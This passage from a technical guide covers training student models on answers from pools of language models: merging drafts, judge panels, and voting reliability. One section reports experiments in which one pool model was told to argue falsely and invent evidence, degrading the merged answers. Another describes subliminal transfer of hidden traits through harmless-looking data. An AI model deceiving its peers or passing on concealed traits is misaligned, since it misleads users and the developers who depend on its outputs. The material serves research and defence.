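| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.30 | 9.29 | 70.8 |

Replacing Qwen1.5-110B with Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 17 points. The result was worse than the 51.3% WizardLM scored alone, even though WizardLM's draft was among those Llama merged. By contrast, removing Llama from the proposers and keeping Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator lowered the score by less than a point. Yet Llama was the best of the four aggregators on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues chose Qwen1.5-110B because it was the most balanced across the three benchmarks, though it led on none of them.

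A strong model can do badly as an aggregator because leaderboards test a different skill, which is how well a model answers a prompt by itself. An aggregator has to read several long drafts, notice where they conflict and leave out the mistakes. The aggregator also writes the final text, so its style probably affects a judge model's verdict. That could explain why Llama's results differ so much between benchmarks, though nobody has tested it.

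A proposer needs to supply material worth keeping, and even a low-scoring answer can do that. In one example from the 2024 paper, a user wants to talk about the song "Smooth". GPT-4 scored WizardLM's draft at 0.99, Qwen1.5-110B's at 0.35 and Llama 3's at 0.00. Qwen1.5-110B then merged the drafts into an answer that scored 0.99. The merged answer mentioned the song's 12 weeks at the top of the US chart, which came from WizardLM's draft, and the singer's band, which came from Llama 3's.

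### Searching for a mixture automatically

Trying every combination by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues also ran a small automated search. They fixed Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator and used the BFGS optimisation algorithm to choose the number and identity of the proposers. Each candidate mixture was scored on 100 prompts, 50 from AlpacaEval and 50 from Arena-Hard. The search dropped Mixtral and DBRX, the two models with the weakest individual scores, and used Llama 3 70B three times alongside other models.

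The new mixture raised the AlpacaEval score from 59.3 to 62.0 and the Arena-Hard score from 71.3 to 71.8, while the MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 9.18 to 9.11. The gains are weaker evidence for the mixture because the 100 validation prompts came from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and none came from MT-Bench.

A hundred prompts is also very few. A win rate of 60% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5 points, nearly twice the gain on AlpacaEval. Testing every mixture on the same prompts removes some of that noise. BFGS is an odd choice because it was designed for quantities that vary smoothly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a method for discrete choices might do better. A developer who copies the idea should search on prompts from the student's intended use and keep a separate set for the final test.

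### A deceptive model in the pool

In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested what happens when one pool member tries to mislead the others. Their mixture had three models that wrote drafts, three that revised them, and Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator. It scored 49.2% on AlpacaEval 2. When they instructed one of the revising models, Llama 3.1 405B, to argue for the opposite conclusion and invent evidence, the score fell to 37.9%. Llama 3.1 70B scores 38.1% by itself, so one deceptive model eliminated the benefit of the mixture.

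They also used QuALITY, a reading test with four options per question. The aggregator could not see the passage, so it had to rely on the other models' arguments. In the worst case, where each model saw only part of the passage, one deceptive model cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%.

A milder version of the test is closer to what a developer is likely to face. All six models saw the full passage. In one run, some of them received a wrong answer presented as correct and argued for it in good faith. In a separate run, the same number argued for the wrong answer and also attacked the right one.

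| Models arguing for a wrong answer | Accuracy, good faith | Accuracy, deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 1 of 6 | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| 4 of 6 | 61.6% | 29.4% |
| 6 of 6 | 27.2% | 8.2% |

An honest mistake by one model did almost no harm because the other five models' answers contradicted it, but a mistake that all six shared was disastrous. A developer who samples six drafts from one model instead of mixing models risks the same problem, because if that model has a firm misconception, all six drafts will probably contain it.

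A larger aggregator only partly solves the problem. On QuALITY, Llama 3.1 405B resisted deception better than the 8B version, but on AlpacaEval the damage was about the same at every size. Filtering the drafts worked better. Wolf and colleagues converted the drafts to vectors, grouped them into two clusters by similarity and discarded the smaller cluster. This raised worst-case accuracy on QuALITY from 44% to 82% and fully restored the AlpacaEval score. But the method relies on the majority being right, so it would also discard a lone correct draft.

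Wolf and colleagues tested answers given to users and did not train a student model, but supervised fine-tuning would copy the deceptive answers along with the rest. A pool should therefore be called "aligned" only if every member is trustworthy, because the merged answer can be deceptive even when the members are trustworthy on average.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A developer might hope to catch a flawed source by reading what it writes. Research on *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, suggests that this isn't always enough. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

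1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a student on about 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" much more often than before.

The original finding was conditional on the student and teacher starting from the same base model, a condition that *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) restates. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the effect did not appear when they started from different ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for two open models, OLMo and Qwen. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored cats chose cats 1.2% of the time,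 down from 2.0% before training.

In newer work, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that transfer does not require a shared starting point, training corpus, size or architecture, though its experiments use only language models that have not gone through post-training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also finds some transfer between different models, but much less than within the same one. Using a different base model is therefore best seen as a way to reduce the risk, which becomes serious when the base model is shared.

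The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues studied it in students trained with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small set of added ones. At the best setting, a Qwen student whose teacher favored wolves named them 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9%. The figure dropped to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction used in training. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. They could not explain why it is strong and consistent in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

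Rewriting the data does not reliably stop the teacher's traits from passing to the student. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites follow-up studies in which traits survived faithful paraphrasing, and others that extend the effect to preference data. Checking the student only for the teacher's known quirk may also miss related traits, which *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often pick up.

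The aggregator is probably the riskiest model in a pool, because it writes every word that the student copies. In one of their 2025 experiments, Wang and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B as both aggregator and student, which meets the shared-base condition exactly. Their main experiments were safer because they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on answers merged by Qwen1.5-110B, which has a different base. Most of the evidence concerns favourite animals, and nobody has shown a harmful trait passing through a mixture of agents. Still, a developer can't tell from a pool's answers alone whether it is aligned, and has to test both the models that wrote the answers and the student trained on them.

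## Writing training answers from several models' drafts

After choosing a pool, the developer can start producing answers for the student to copy. The best-documented method is the mixture of agents (MoA), which Wang and colleagues designed in 2024 for answering users directly. That use is slow, because users see nothing until every proposer has finished. It is also expensive. In 2025 Wang and colleagues priced their mixture at $5.60 per million tokens, against $0.20 for the small Llama model they trained with it. Training a student moves the expense to the start, because the mixture answers each training prompt once and afterwards only the student has to run.

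### The layer equation and the prompt

A mixture has $l$ layers with up to $n$ models in each. If $x_1$ is the user's prompt and $A_{i,j}$ is model $j$ in layer $i$, the output of layer $i$ is

$$y_i = \bigoplus_{j=1}^{n} \big[A_{i,j}(x_i)\big] + x_1, \qquad x_{i+1} = y_i$$

The plus sign joins two pieces of text, and $\bigoplus$ pastes the $n$ outputs into a fixed template. In the first layer, each model answers the user's prompt independently. The filled template and the user's prompt together form $x_2$, the input to every model in the second layer. The last layer needs only one model, the aggregator, and its answer is the final output. This takes $n(l-1)+1$ model calls, so four proposers and two layers need five. Because the models exchange only text, a developer can mix models from different companies without access to their weights.

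Wang and colleagues call the template the aggregate-and-synthesize prompt. In it, they tell the aggregator that several open-source models have answered the latest query and ask it to write a single high-quality response. They warn that some of the information "may be biased or incorrect" and that the aggregator shouldn't simply replicate the answers. They also ask for a reply that is both accurate and comprehensive. These aims can conflict, because including a doubtful detail makes an answer look more comprehensive.

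The first merge brings most of the benefit. On AlpacaEval 2, merging six models' drafts raised Qwen1.5-110B's score by 17 points, and adding another layer of six models between the drafts and the final merge raised it by only 4 more. The pattern was similar on the MATH competition problems, where the answers are known. Llama 3 70B solved 45.6% alone, 58.4% after one merge, and 57.8% with the extra layer. WizardLM, the best of the six models working alone, solved 54.4%.

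Wang and colleagues used two layers to produce their training data, which they considered sufficient. Later work supports using few layers. In *ReM-MoA* (2026), which proposes a fix for deep mixtures, a standard mixture's score rose from 65.0 to 70.0 as layers were added, then fell to 61.0. In another of the paper's tests, the score fell each time layers were added, from 61.5 to 52.4. *VeriMoA* (2025), which covers mixtures that write code for hardware design, gives a plausible reason. A good solution from an early layer can be lost when a later model hallucinates or merges answers badly.

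### The pasta question, merged well and badly

Take the three drafts about cooking pasta in the mountains. Suppose Model B's draft, the long one that wrongly gives 80°C, also makes a useful point: turning up the heat won't help. A good aggregator might write:

> Air pressure falls with height, so water boils at a lower temperature and the pasta cooks more slowly. Turning up the heat won't help, because boiling water doesn't get any hotter. The pasta will need a few extra minutes.

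This answer keeps the explanation that A and B share, adds B's practical point, and leaves out B's wrong temperature and C's claim about minerals. The claim about minerals is fairly easy to catch because two drafts contradict it. The temperature is harder because neither of the other drafts gives one. To reject it, the aggregator must have learned that water boils at about 90°C at 3,000 metres, or at least treat the number as too doubtful to include.

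If it doesn't know, the merged answer may look like this:

> Air pressure falls with height, so water boils at a lower temperature, only about 80°C at 3,000 metres, and the pasta cooks more slowly. Turning up the heat won't help, because boiling water doesn't get any hotter. The pasta will need a few extra minutes.

A reader could easily prefer this version because it's more specific and otherwise identical. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), whose loss is the sum of $-\log \pi_\theta$ over the words of the target, would teach the wrong number along with the rest. The student's training data doesn't include the drafts, so nothing in it shows that the number came from one model and the explanation from two.

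Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, compared merged answers with the drafts behind them and found that most of the wording came straight from the drafts, with a small amount of new text to connect the pieces. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that merged answers tended to resemble the drafts that GPT-4 preferred. Merging can also improve on every draft. When a user asked how to become an author, GPT-4 gave none of the six drafts more than 0.16 out of 1, while the merged answer, which combined advice from several of them, scored 0.33. These results don't show how often false details survive merging, which a developer could measure by merging drafts with known errors and checking the resulting text.

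### Training a student on merged answers

Wang and colleagues presented Mixture of Agents Alignment (MoAA) at ICML 2025. It has an SFT stage followed by a preference stage in which several models act as the judge. The SFT stage uses about 66,000 prompts, roughly 61,000 from UltraFeedback and 5,000 multi-turn conversations from UltraChat. WizardLM-2-8x22B, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the drafts, and Qwen1.5-110B merged them.

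In a conversation, the mixture answers the user's messages in order. For each new message, the models see the earlier messages and the merged answers to them. The user's later messages were written in reply to different answers, so they may not fit the merged ones. For example, a user may write "Can you expand on your third point?" when the merged answer has only two points. Wang and colleagues say they saw little of this in their data, but they give no count.

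They trained four students that could already follow instructions. The table gives each one's scores before and after SFT.

| Student | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.33 → 43.77 | 19.5 → 40.8 | 8.01 → 8.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.43 → 53.79 | 42.0 → 47.6 | 8.48 → 8.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.01 → 42.61 | 20.6 → 31.9 | not reported |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 → 35.4 | 14.2 → 21.9 | 7.64 → 8.11 |

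The main result is for Llama 3.1 8B, but the size of its gains depends on which baseline is used. Elsewhere in the same paper, the untrained model scores 26.06 on AlpacaEval 2, 28.0 on Arena-Hard and 8.34 on MT-Bench. With those baselines, the Arena-Hard gain shrinks from 21.3 points to 12.8, the AlpacaEval gain shrinks only from 21.4 to 17.7, and the MT-Bench gain disappears. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference between the baselines. Judge models gave all of these scores, and the trained model's average on tests with known answers fell slightly.

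Gemma 2 9B gained less. Wang and colleagues suspect that its makers had already trained it heavily on a stronger model's outputs, in ways that suit these benchmarks. After training on merged answers to UltraFeedback alone, its MT-Bench score fell from 8.48 to 7.88. Adding the 5,000 conversations, which are multi-turn like MT-Bench's questions, raised the score to 8.65.

Together AI's *Mixture-of-Agents Alignment* (2025) also gives inconsistent learning rates for SFT, $8\times10^{-6}$ in the main text and $8\times10^{-7}$ in the appendix, which makes the experiment harder to repeat. The paper announces the release of its training data and model weights, so others can use the data without settling which rate is right.

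### Merging, collecting and selecting

A student might improve simply because it is trained on more prompts, or because five strong models are better teachers than one. Wang and colleagues tested these explanations by training Llama 3.1 8B on different answers to the same prompts. The five models in the table are the four proposers and Qwen1.5-110B.

| Training answers | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
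|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 22.33 | 19.5 | 8.01 |
| The datasets' original answers | 14.50 | 11.7 | 7.73 |
| One of the five models at random | 25.30 | 26.4 | 8.19 |
| All five models' answers | 27.23 | 26.7 | 8.17 |
| Best of five, chosen by a reward model | 35.62 | 38.6 | 8.36 |
| Merged answers | 43.77 | 40.8 | 8.33 |

Training on the datasets' original answers made the student worse, so extra training on these prompts can't explain the gain. Many of those answers came from models much weaker than Llama 3.1 8B.

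Using all five models' answers gave the student five times as much data and hardly any advantage over picking one at random. The SFT loss explains why. If model $k$ writes answer $y$ with probability $p_k(y)$, the student that best fits all five sets of answers is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k(y)$$

This student learns to imitate a model chosen at random for each prompt. The target is the same if the developer makes the random choice before training. Copying more answers per prompt makes the target less noisy but doesn't improve it.

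The teachers' own scores suggest that merging worked mainly by producing better answers to copy. On AlpacaEval 2, the five models average 44.6% when each answers alone, and the student trained on randomly picked answers from them scored 19 points lower. The mixture scores 62.5%, and its student also scored about 19 points lower. If merged text were unusually easy or hard to learn from, the gaps would probably differ more.

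The strongest alternative to merging the five answers is selecting the best one. Selection achieved about 60% of merging's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 90% of it on Arena-Hard, and it scored slightly higher than merging on MT-Bench. Merging's 2.2-point lead on Arena-Hard is weak evidence that it is better, since a win rate near 40% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points. However, selection needed ArmoRM, a reward model trained for the purpose, whereas the aggregator needed only a prompt.

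Khairi and colleagues compared merging with selection again, using newer models and giving both methods the same drafts. Their five teachers were Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Command A, a 111-billion-parameter Cohere model that also did the merging. They translated 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts into nine languages, then trained one 111-billion-parameter student on merged answers and another on answers chosen by Cohere's reward model. On multilingual chat prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, the student won 22.8% of comparisons against Gemini 2.5 Flash before this training, 43.8% after training on selected answers and 46.3% after training on merged answers. On translation, it scored 82.0 before training, 83.0 with selected answers and 83.8 with merged answers.

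Merging beat selection in both tests, but selection achieved nearly 90% of the chat gain. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter student gained from merging on translation but not on chat. A developer with a good reward model and a tight budget could reasonably use selection instead.

The strongest evidence for merging in this work comes from questions with known answers. On the training questions of GeoFactX, a geography test in five languages, the merged answers were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the selected answers and 48.9% for the best single teacher. Command A, the aggregator, scored 40.5% alone, the lowest of the five teachers, so its merged answers were far more accurate than its own. Training on merged answers raised the student's accuracy by 7.1 points, compared with 5.2 for selected answers. Results on school maths problems were mixed, and merging sometimes did worse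 than selecting. In maths, one draft may be entirely right and the others entirely wrong, which leaves little to combine.

The size of the aggregator also matters. Khairi and colleagues tested aggregators from 4 billion to 111 billion parameters and found that small models were more useful for choosing an answer than for merging several. Moving from a 27-billion-parameter aggregator to Command A raised the win rate of merged answers by 5.5 points. They also found that the aggregator slightly favoured the drafts it read first, although Wang and colleagues had noticed little effect of order. Shuffling the drafts for each prompt keeps this preference from consistently favouring one model and needs no extra model calls.

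Neither team trained a student on merged drafts from the single best teacher, the Self-MoA approach that Li and colleagues recommend for direct answers. Khairi and colleagues came close by merging five drafts from DeepSeek-V3. The resulting training answers had a win rate of 59.0%, against 65.4% when the drafts came from all five teachers, and they conclude that the single-teacher method performs significantly worse. But Li and colleagues sampled from the strongest model available, while Khairi and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as weaker on this benchmark. Dropping Kimi K2 from the pool lowered the score by 2.5 points, so drafts from Kimi K2 alone would have made a fairer test.

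### GPT-4o as the teacher, and the cost

A developer who can pay for a closed model might prefer to train on that model's answers instead of pooled ones. Wang and colleagues tried this with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, using the same prompts. They report the results only in charts, where the model trained on the mixture's answers does better on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and the model trained on GPT-4o's answers does better on MT-Bench.

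That fits the two teachers' own scores. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o scored 57.5% on AlpacaEval 2, below the mixture's 62.5%, but was very slightly ahead on MT-Bench, 9.19 to 9.17. The comparison shows that five open models from 2024 could replace one closed model from the same year as a source of chat answers. It is weak evidence about current models, so a developer choosing between them would have to run the test again.

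Answering the UltraFeedback prompts cost $365.95 with the mixture and $429.45 with GPT-4o, a saving of 14.8%. Wang and colleagues put the saving at about 23%, while Together AI, where several of them work, gives 15% in its announcement. The four proposers account for only $134.57 of the mixture's cost, so the aggregator must account for the remaining $231, more than 60% of the total. The aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B, was the most expensive of the five models per token and had to read four drafts before writing each answer.

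Those prices strengthen the case for selection, which would replace the merge with one more draft and a pass through an 8-billion-parameter reward model. That should cost far less than $231. The difference is trivial for a company at this scale, but it would add up over millions of prompts or with reasoning models that write very long drafts.

### Can a pool improve its own best model?

Wang and colleagues tested whether a mixture could improve the strongest model in its pool, or only help weaker models catch up. They had Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B draft answers, then had Gemma merge the drafts and trained it on the merged answers.

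| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.88 | 16.3 | 7.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.06 | 28.0 | 8.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.54 | 40.6 | 8.49 |
| Gemma trained on the mixture's answers | 54.19 | 44.0 | 8.78 |
| The mixture itself | 58.62 | 48.1 | 8.65 |

Gemma improved on all three benchmarks. Wang and colleagues argue from this result that the approach could improve the best open models "without reliance on stronger external supervision".

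Gemma had no stronger teacher in the narrow sense that no model better than Gemma wrote any of the new training answers. But the teacher was the whole mixture, which scored 10 points above Gemma on AlpacaEval 2. (An appendix gives the mixture's score as 56.62 instead of 58.62, which would make the gap 8 points.) Gemma learned to produce in one call part of what the mixture produced in four. That gain is real, but limited by how much better the mixture is than its best member.

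The experiment also can't show that the two weaker models contributed anything. Gemma might have done as well by merging several of its own drafts, and Self-MoA suggests that this is a serious possibility. Training on Gemma-only merges would settle the question, but Wang and colleagues report no such control. If Gemma's own drafts are enough, the developer doesn't need to pay for a pool of models.

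The choice of aggregator mattered. With the same three proposers, Llama 3.1 8B as aggregator scored only 30.73 on AlpacaEval 2, and Mistral 7B scored 26.75. Both did better than they do alone, but far worse than the 48.54 Gemma scores alone, even though they had Gemma's draft to work from. If the best model in a pool can't merge drafts well, training it on the pool's merged answers would improve it little.

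Together AI goes further than the paper, calling the result strong evidence for a pipeline that could "continuously enhance model performance", but the evidence comes from a single round. A second round would put the improved Gemma back into the mixture, produce new answers and train again, and the gains would continue only as long as the new mixture outperformed its best member. Errors could also accumulate, because the aggregator would have learned any false details that survived the previous merge.

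Theory supports the part of the claim about compression. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) proves that one model can learn from the majority vote of many, using only prompts without known answers, and keep an error guarantee of the same order as the vote's. The proof covers votes over step-by-step solutions, not merged chat answers. Even in that setting, the prompts without answers serve only to copy the ensemble into a single model.

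### Debate, routing and on-policy distillation

Some later projects still use many models to teach one, but replace merging with other methods. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of one model debate a problem over several rounds, criticising one another's reasoning. They kept only reasoning that reached the known correct answer, and favoured examples in which a copy corrected a mistake after criticism. Training on this reasoning raised accuracy by 4.8% on average across many combinations of teachers, students and datasets.

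Plain SFT on the debates helped on some datasets but not on others. The steadier method was to train a separate reward model to score each step of the reasoning and then use reinforcement learning. Using more than five debaters didn't help the smallest student, which had 0.6 billion parameters, and sometimes made it worse. Luo and colleagues think the student couldn't absorb such varied reasoning. Gains were smallest on a medical exam that depends on factual knowledge, since a debate can teach a student to check its steps but can't easily supply facts it lacks.

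Another alternative is to use a single teacher for each prompt, which avoids writing most of the drafts. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) trains a router to choose the teacher based on the quality of its answer and how easily the student can learn from it. It measures ease of learning by the probability that the student already gives to the answer. The strongest teacher is not always the right one, because a student may fail to learn from an answer very different from what it would write itself. A merged answer could have the same problem, and MoAA has no step that checks for it.

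The method that large developers describe most often in 2026 is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) lists reports from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Kimi that use it. A developer first trains several specialists, such as one for coding and one for conversation, and then combines their abilities in one student. The student writes its own answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that subject gives its probabilities for each next token. Training reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models at each token:

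$$D = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(v)$ and $\pi_T(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $v$. Suppose the student has written "Water at 3,000 metres boils at about" and gives 50% each to "80" and "90" as the next token, while the teacher gives 10% to "80" and 90% to "90". Then $D$ is 0.51, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities move to the teacher's, which corrects the student at the token where it might have gone wrong.

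The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model built from twelve specialists, argues that SFT on written answers gives the student no guidance once its own mistakes lead to situations the teachers' text doesn't cover. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialists, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and tool use and one for helpfulness and safety. In all three projects, a single teacher supervises each answer, so the teachers' outputs are not merged.

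This method suits a company that owns its teachers, because it needs their probabilities for every possible token. A developer who receives only text from other companies' models doesn't have these probabilities and still has to choose between merged and selected answers. This disadvantage may be smaller than the technical reports suggest. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned training on fixed teacher outputs matches the on-policy method, and that averaging or otherwise combining the specialists' weights recovers most of the gains.

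## Using several models as the judge

After SFT, the student writes answers much like the ones it was trained on, but their quality varies between attempts at the same prompt. MoAA's preference stage uses this variation. The student answers a prompt several times, a panel of models from the pool picks the best and worst answers, and DPO trains the student on that pair. The pool's models only judge at this stage, so the student doesn't train on text they wrote.

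### The procedure

Wang and colleagues ran this stage on 6,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Each prompt goes through these steps:

1. The student writes five answers at a temperature of 0.8, which make ten possible pairs.
2. For each pair, a model reads the prompt and both answers and picks the three most relevant criteria from a list of eight: instruction adherence, relevance, accuracy, depth, clarity, helpfulness, safety and robustness.
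3. Three proposers (Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2-72B) each assess both answers on those criteria, in words ranging from "exceptional" to "inadequate".
4. An aggregator, Qwen2-72B again, reads the three assessments, looks for bias and mistakes in them, and names a winner.
5. The panel judges the same pair with the answers in the opposite order, because judge models tend to favour one position.
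6. The verdicts on all ten pairs give a ranking. The top answer becomes the chosen one and the bottom answer the rejected one.

The aggregator can choose one proposer's answer over the other two if the reasons given for it look better, so the verdict isn't a majority vote. Qwen2-72B is both a proposer and the aggregator, so any error it has learned enters the verdict twice.

The procedure needs a lot of computation. Judging ten pairs of answers in both orders requires 20 verdicts, and each verdict takes four model calls. The total is 80 calls per prompt and 480,000 for the whole set, not counting the choice of criteria. ArmoRM, the trained reward model from the earlier comparison of merging and selecting, scores each answer once, so it needs five passes per prompt.

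Wang and colleagues also tried pairs of answers written by the mixture instead of the student. The student improved less, probably because those answers were too unlike its own.

### One prompt, five answers

If the student answers the pasta question five times, each answer is paired with each of the other four. Each pair is judged in both orders, so an answer can win up to eight verdicts.

| Answer | Content | Verdicts won |
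|---|---|---|
| 1 | The correct explanation in two sentences | 6 |
| 2 | The correct explanation at greater length, with the false figure of 80°C | 8 |
| 3 | Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, with no reason given | 3 |
| 4 | Minerals in the water slow the cooking | 3 |
| 5 | Cold air around the pan slows the cooking | 0 |

Answers 1 and 2 are the close pair, and they are judged on accuracy, depth and clarity. Gemma and Llama pick answer 2 because it has more detail, and they count the 80°C as part of that detail. Qwen marks the number as doubtful and picks answer 1. But Qwen is also the aggregator, and when given two assessments for answer 2 and one for answer 1, it goes with the majority in both orders.

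Answers 3 and 4 each beat the other once, because the panel picks whichever comes first. This doesn't affect the result, since DPO uses only the top-ranked and bottom-ranked answers.

The preference pair is therefore answer 2 over answer 5. Training on it makes the student more likely to give the false 80°C figure, and the procedure discards answer 1, which contains no mistakes. If the aggregator had given more weight to Qwen's doubt, answers 1 and 2 would have swapped places and the student would have trained on a correct answer.

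### Accuracy of the pooled judge

RewardBench tests judges on pairs of answers where the better one is already agreed. Wang and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 94.8 | 59.1 | 86.4 | 83.3 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 96.2 | 64.6 | 86.0 | 86.1 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
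| Panel without choosing criteria | 95.5 | 68.8 | 88.1 | 85.6 | 84.5 |
| Panel with chosen criteria | 94.7 | 69.4 | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.6 |
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 | 90.4 |

The full panel beat its best member by 1.6 points, but pooling accounts for only 0.5. The other 1.1 came from choosing criteria for each pair, which Wang and colleagues call criteria filtering. It helped most on safety and reasoning. If a user asks how to build a bomb, a judge that looks for helpfulness will prefer the wrong answer. A single judge could also filter criteria, but the paper doesn't report how well Llama alone does with filtering.

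ArmoRM was nearly 5 points ahead of the panel on RewardBench. On PPE, a newer benchmark of 18,000 items covering human preferences and reasoning, the panel did better, averaging 66.1% against 63.4% for Llama alone and 61.0% for ArmoRM. Wang and colleagues argue that developers have tuned reward models to RewardBench since it came out, which makes those models look better than they are. The scores of another trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27b, support this. It was 9 points above the panel on RewardBench and 9.5 below it on PPE.

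A prompted panel may therefore handle unfamiliar comparisons better than a network trained on one kind of preference data. But the panel is still far from reliable, as it chose the correct answer only 58% of the time on the PPE items drawn from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), however, gives some evidence that training one judge on some human labels can help more than adding judges when the judgment is narrow. It collects human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. One Qwen3-8B judge trained on those preferences matched them better than a majority vote of eight prompted judges.

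### The student after DPO

Better judgments are useful only if they produce a better student model. Wang and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B each time, sampled five answers per prompt, and changed only the judge.

| Judge for the preference pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 43.77 | 40.8 | 8.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.35 | 45.1 | 8.36 |
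| Qwen2-72B | 55.80 | 43.5 | 8.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 56.81 | 48.8 | 8.31 |
| Panel | 57.23 | 48.3 | 8.58 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 55.05 | 44.1 | 8.76 |
| ArmoRM | 57.79 | 42.3 | 8.56 |

The student trained on the panel's verdicts barely differs from the one trained on Gemma's alone. It scores 0.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.5 points lower on Arena-Hard, both well within the noise of about 2 points on each score. It also leads by 0.27 on MT-Bench. Judging with Gemma alone would take a quarter of the model calls.

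Training with any judge in the table raised the student's AlpacaEval 2 score by at least 11 points, and using the best judge added less than 3 points to that. Most of the gain therefore came from training the student on its own better and worse answers, which any competent judge could sort well enough.

The panel's one real advantage is that the developer doesn't have to guess which judge to use. Nobody could have known in advance to choose Gemma, which was the weakest of the three members on RewardBench. A developer who went by that benchmark would have picked Llama and ended up 3.7 points lower on Arena-Hard than with Gemma. A cheaper solution would be to train a few small students with different single judges and compare them.

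Llama 3.1 8B's average score on four tests with known answers fell from 52.7% to 50.2% after SFT, then rose only to 51.4% after DPO. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell at both stages, from 66.7% to 57.9% and then to 53.5%.

### When agreement is evidence

The case for a panel goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than any one of them, provided each is right more often than not. If five judges are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

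$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

The sum adds the chances that exactly three, four or five of the five models are right. With $p = 0.7$ the terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. The table shows that this result is fragile.

| Five judges | Majority right |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 70% of the time | 83.7% |
| Each right 70% of the time, but all giving one shared verdict on half the questions | 76.8% |
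| Independent, each right on 95% of one half of the questions and 45% of the other half | 70.3% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 31.7% |

If five judges are each right 70% of the time but always give the same verdict on half the questions, their majority vote is no more accurate than a single judge on that half. On the other half, where they judge independently, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, which brings its overall accuracy to 76.8%. Three fully independent judges would be more accurate, at 78.4%.

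In the third row, each judge is still right 70% of the time on average, but voting barely improves overall accuracy. It raises accuracy on the easy half from 95% to 99.9% and lowers it on the hard half from 45% to 40.7%. A developer therefore can't tell from the judges' average accuracy whether a panel will help. Voting lowers accuracy on any kind of question that misleads most of the judges, such as a choice between a plain answer and one with a precise but false number.

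Unanimity can also be weak evidence that a verdict is right. If the five judges were independent and each right 70% of the time, a unanimous verdict would be right 98.6% of the time. If they always gave the same verdict on half the questions and judged the other half independently, a unanimous verdict would be right only 74.2% of the time, because most unanimous verdicts would come from the first half, where five judges are no more reliable than one.

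The members of MoAA's panel can't have been close to independent. A majority vote of three independent judges with the members' accuracies in each RewardBench category would average about 90%, while the panel scored 84.5% without criteria selection and 85.6% with it. The comparison is rough because MoAA's aggregator reads the members' arguments instead of counting votes, but this did not bring the panel up to 90%.

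### How often models share their mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, using existing answers from two leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
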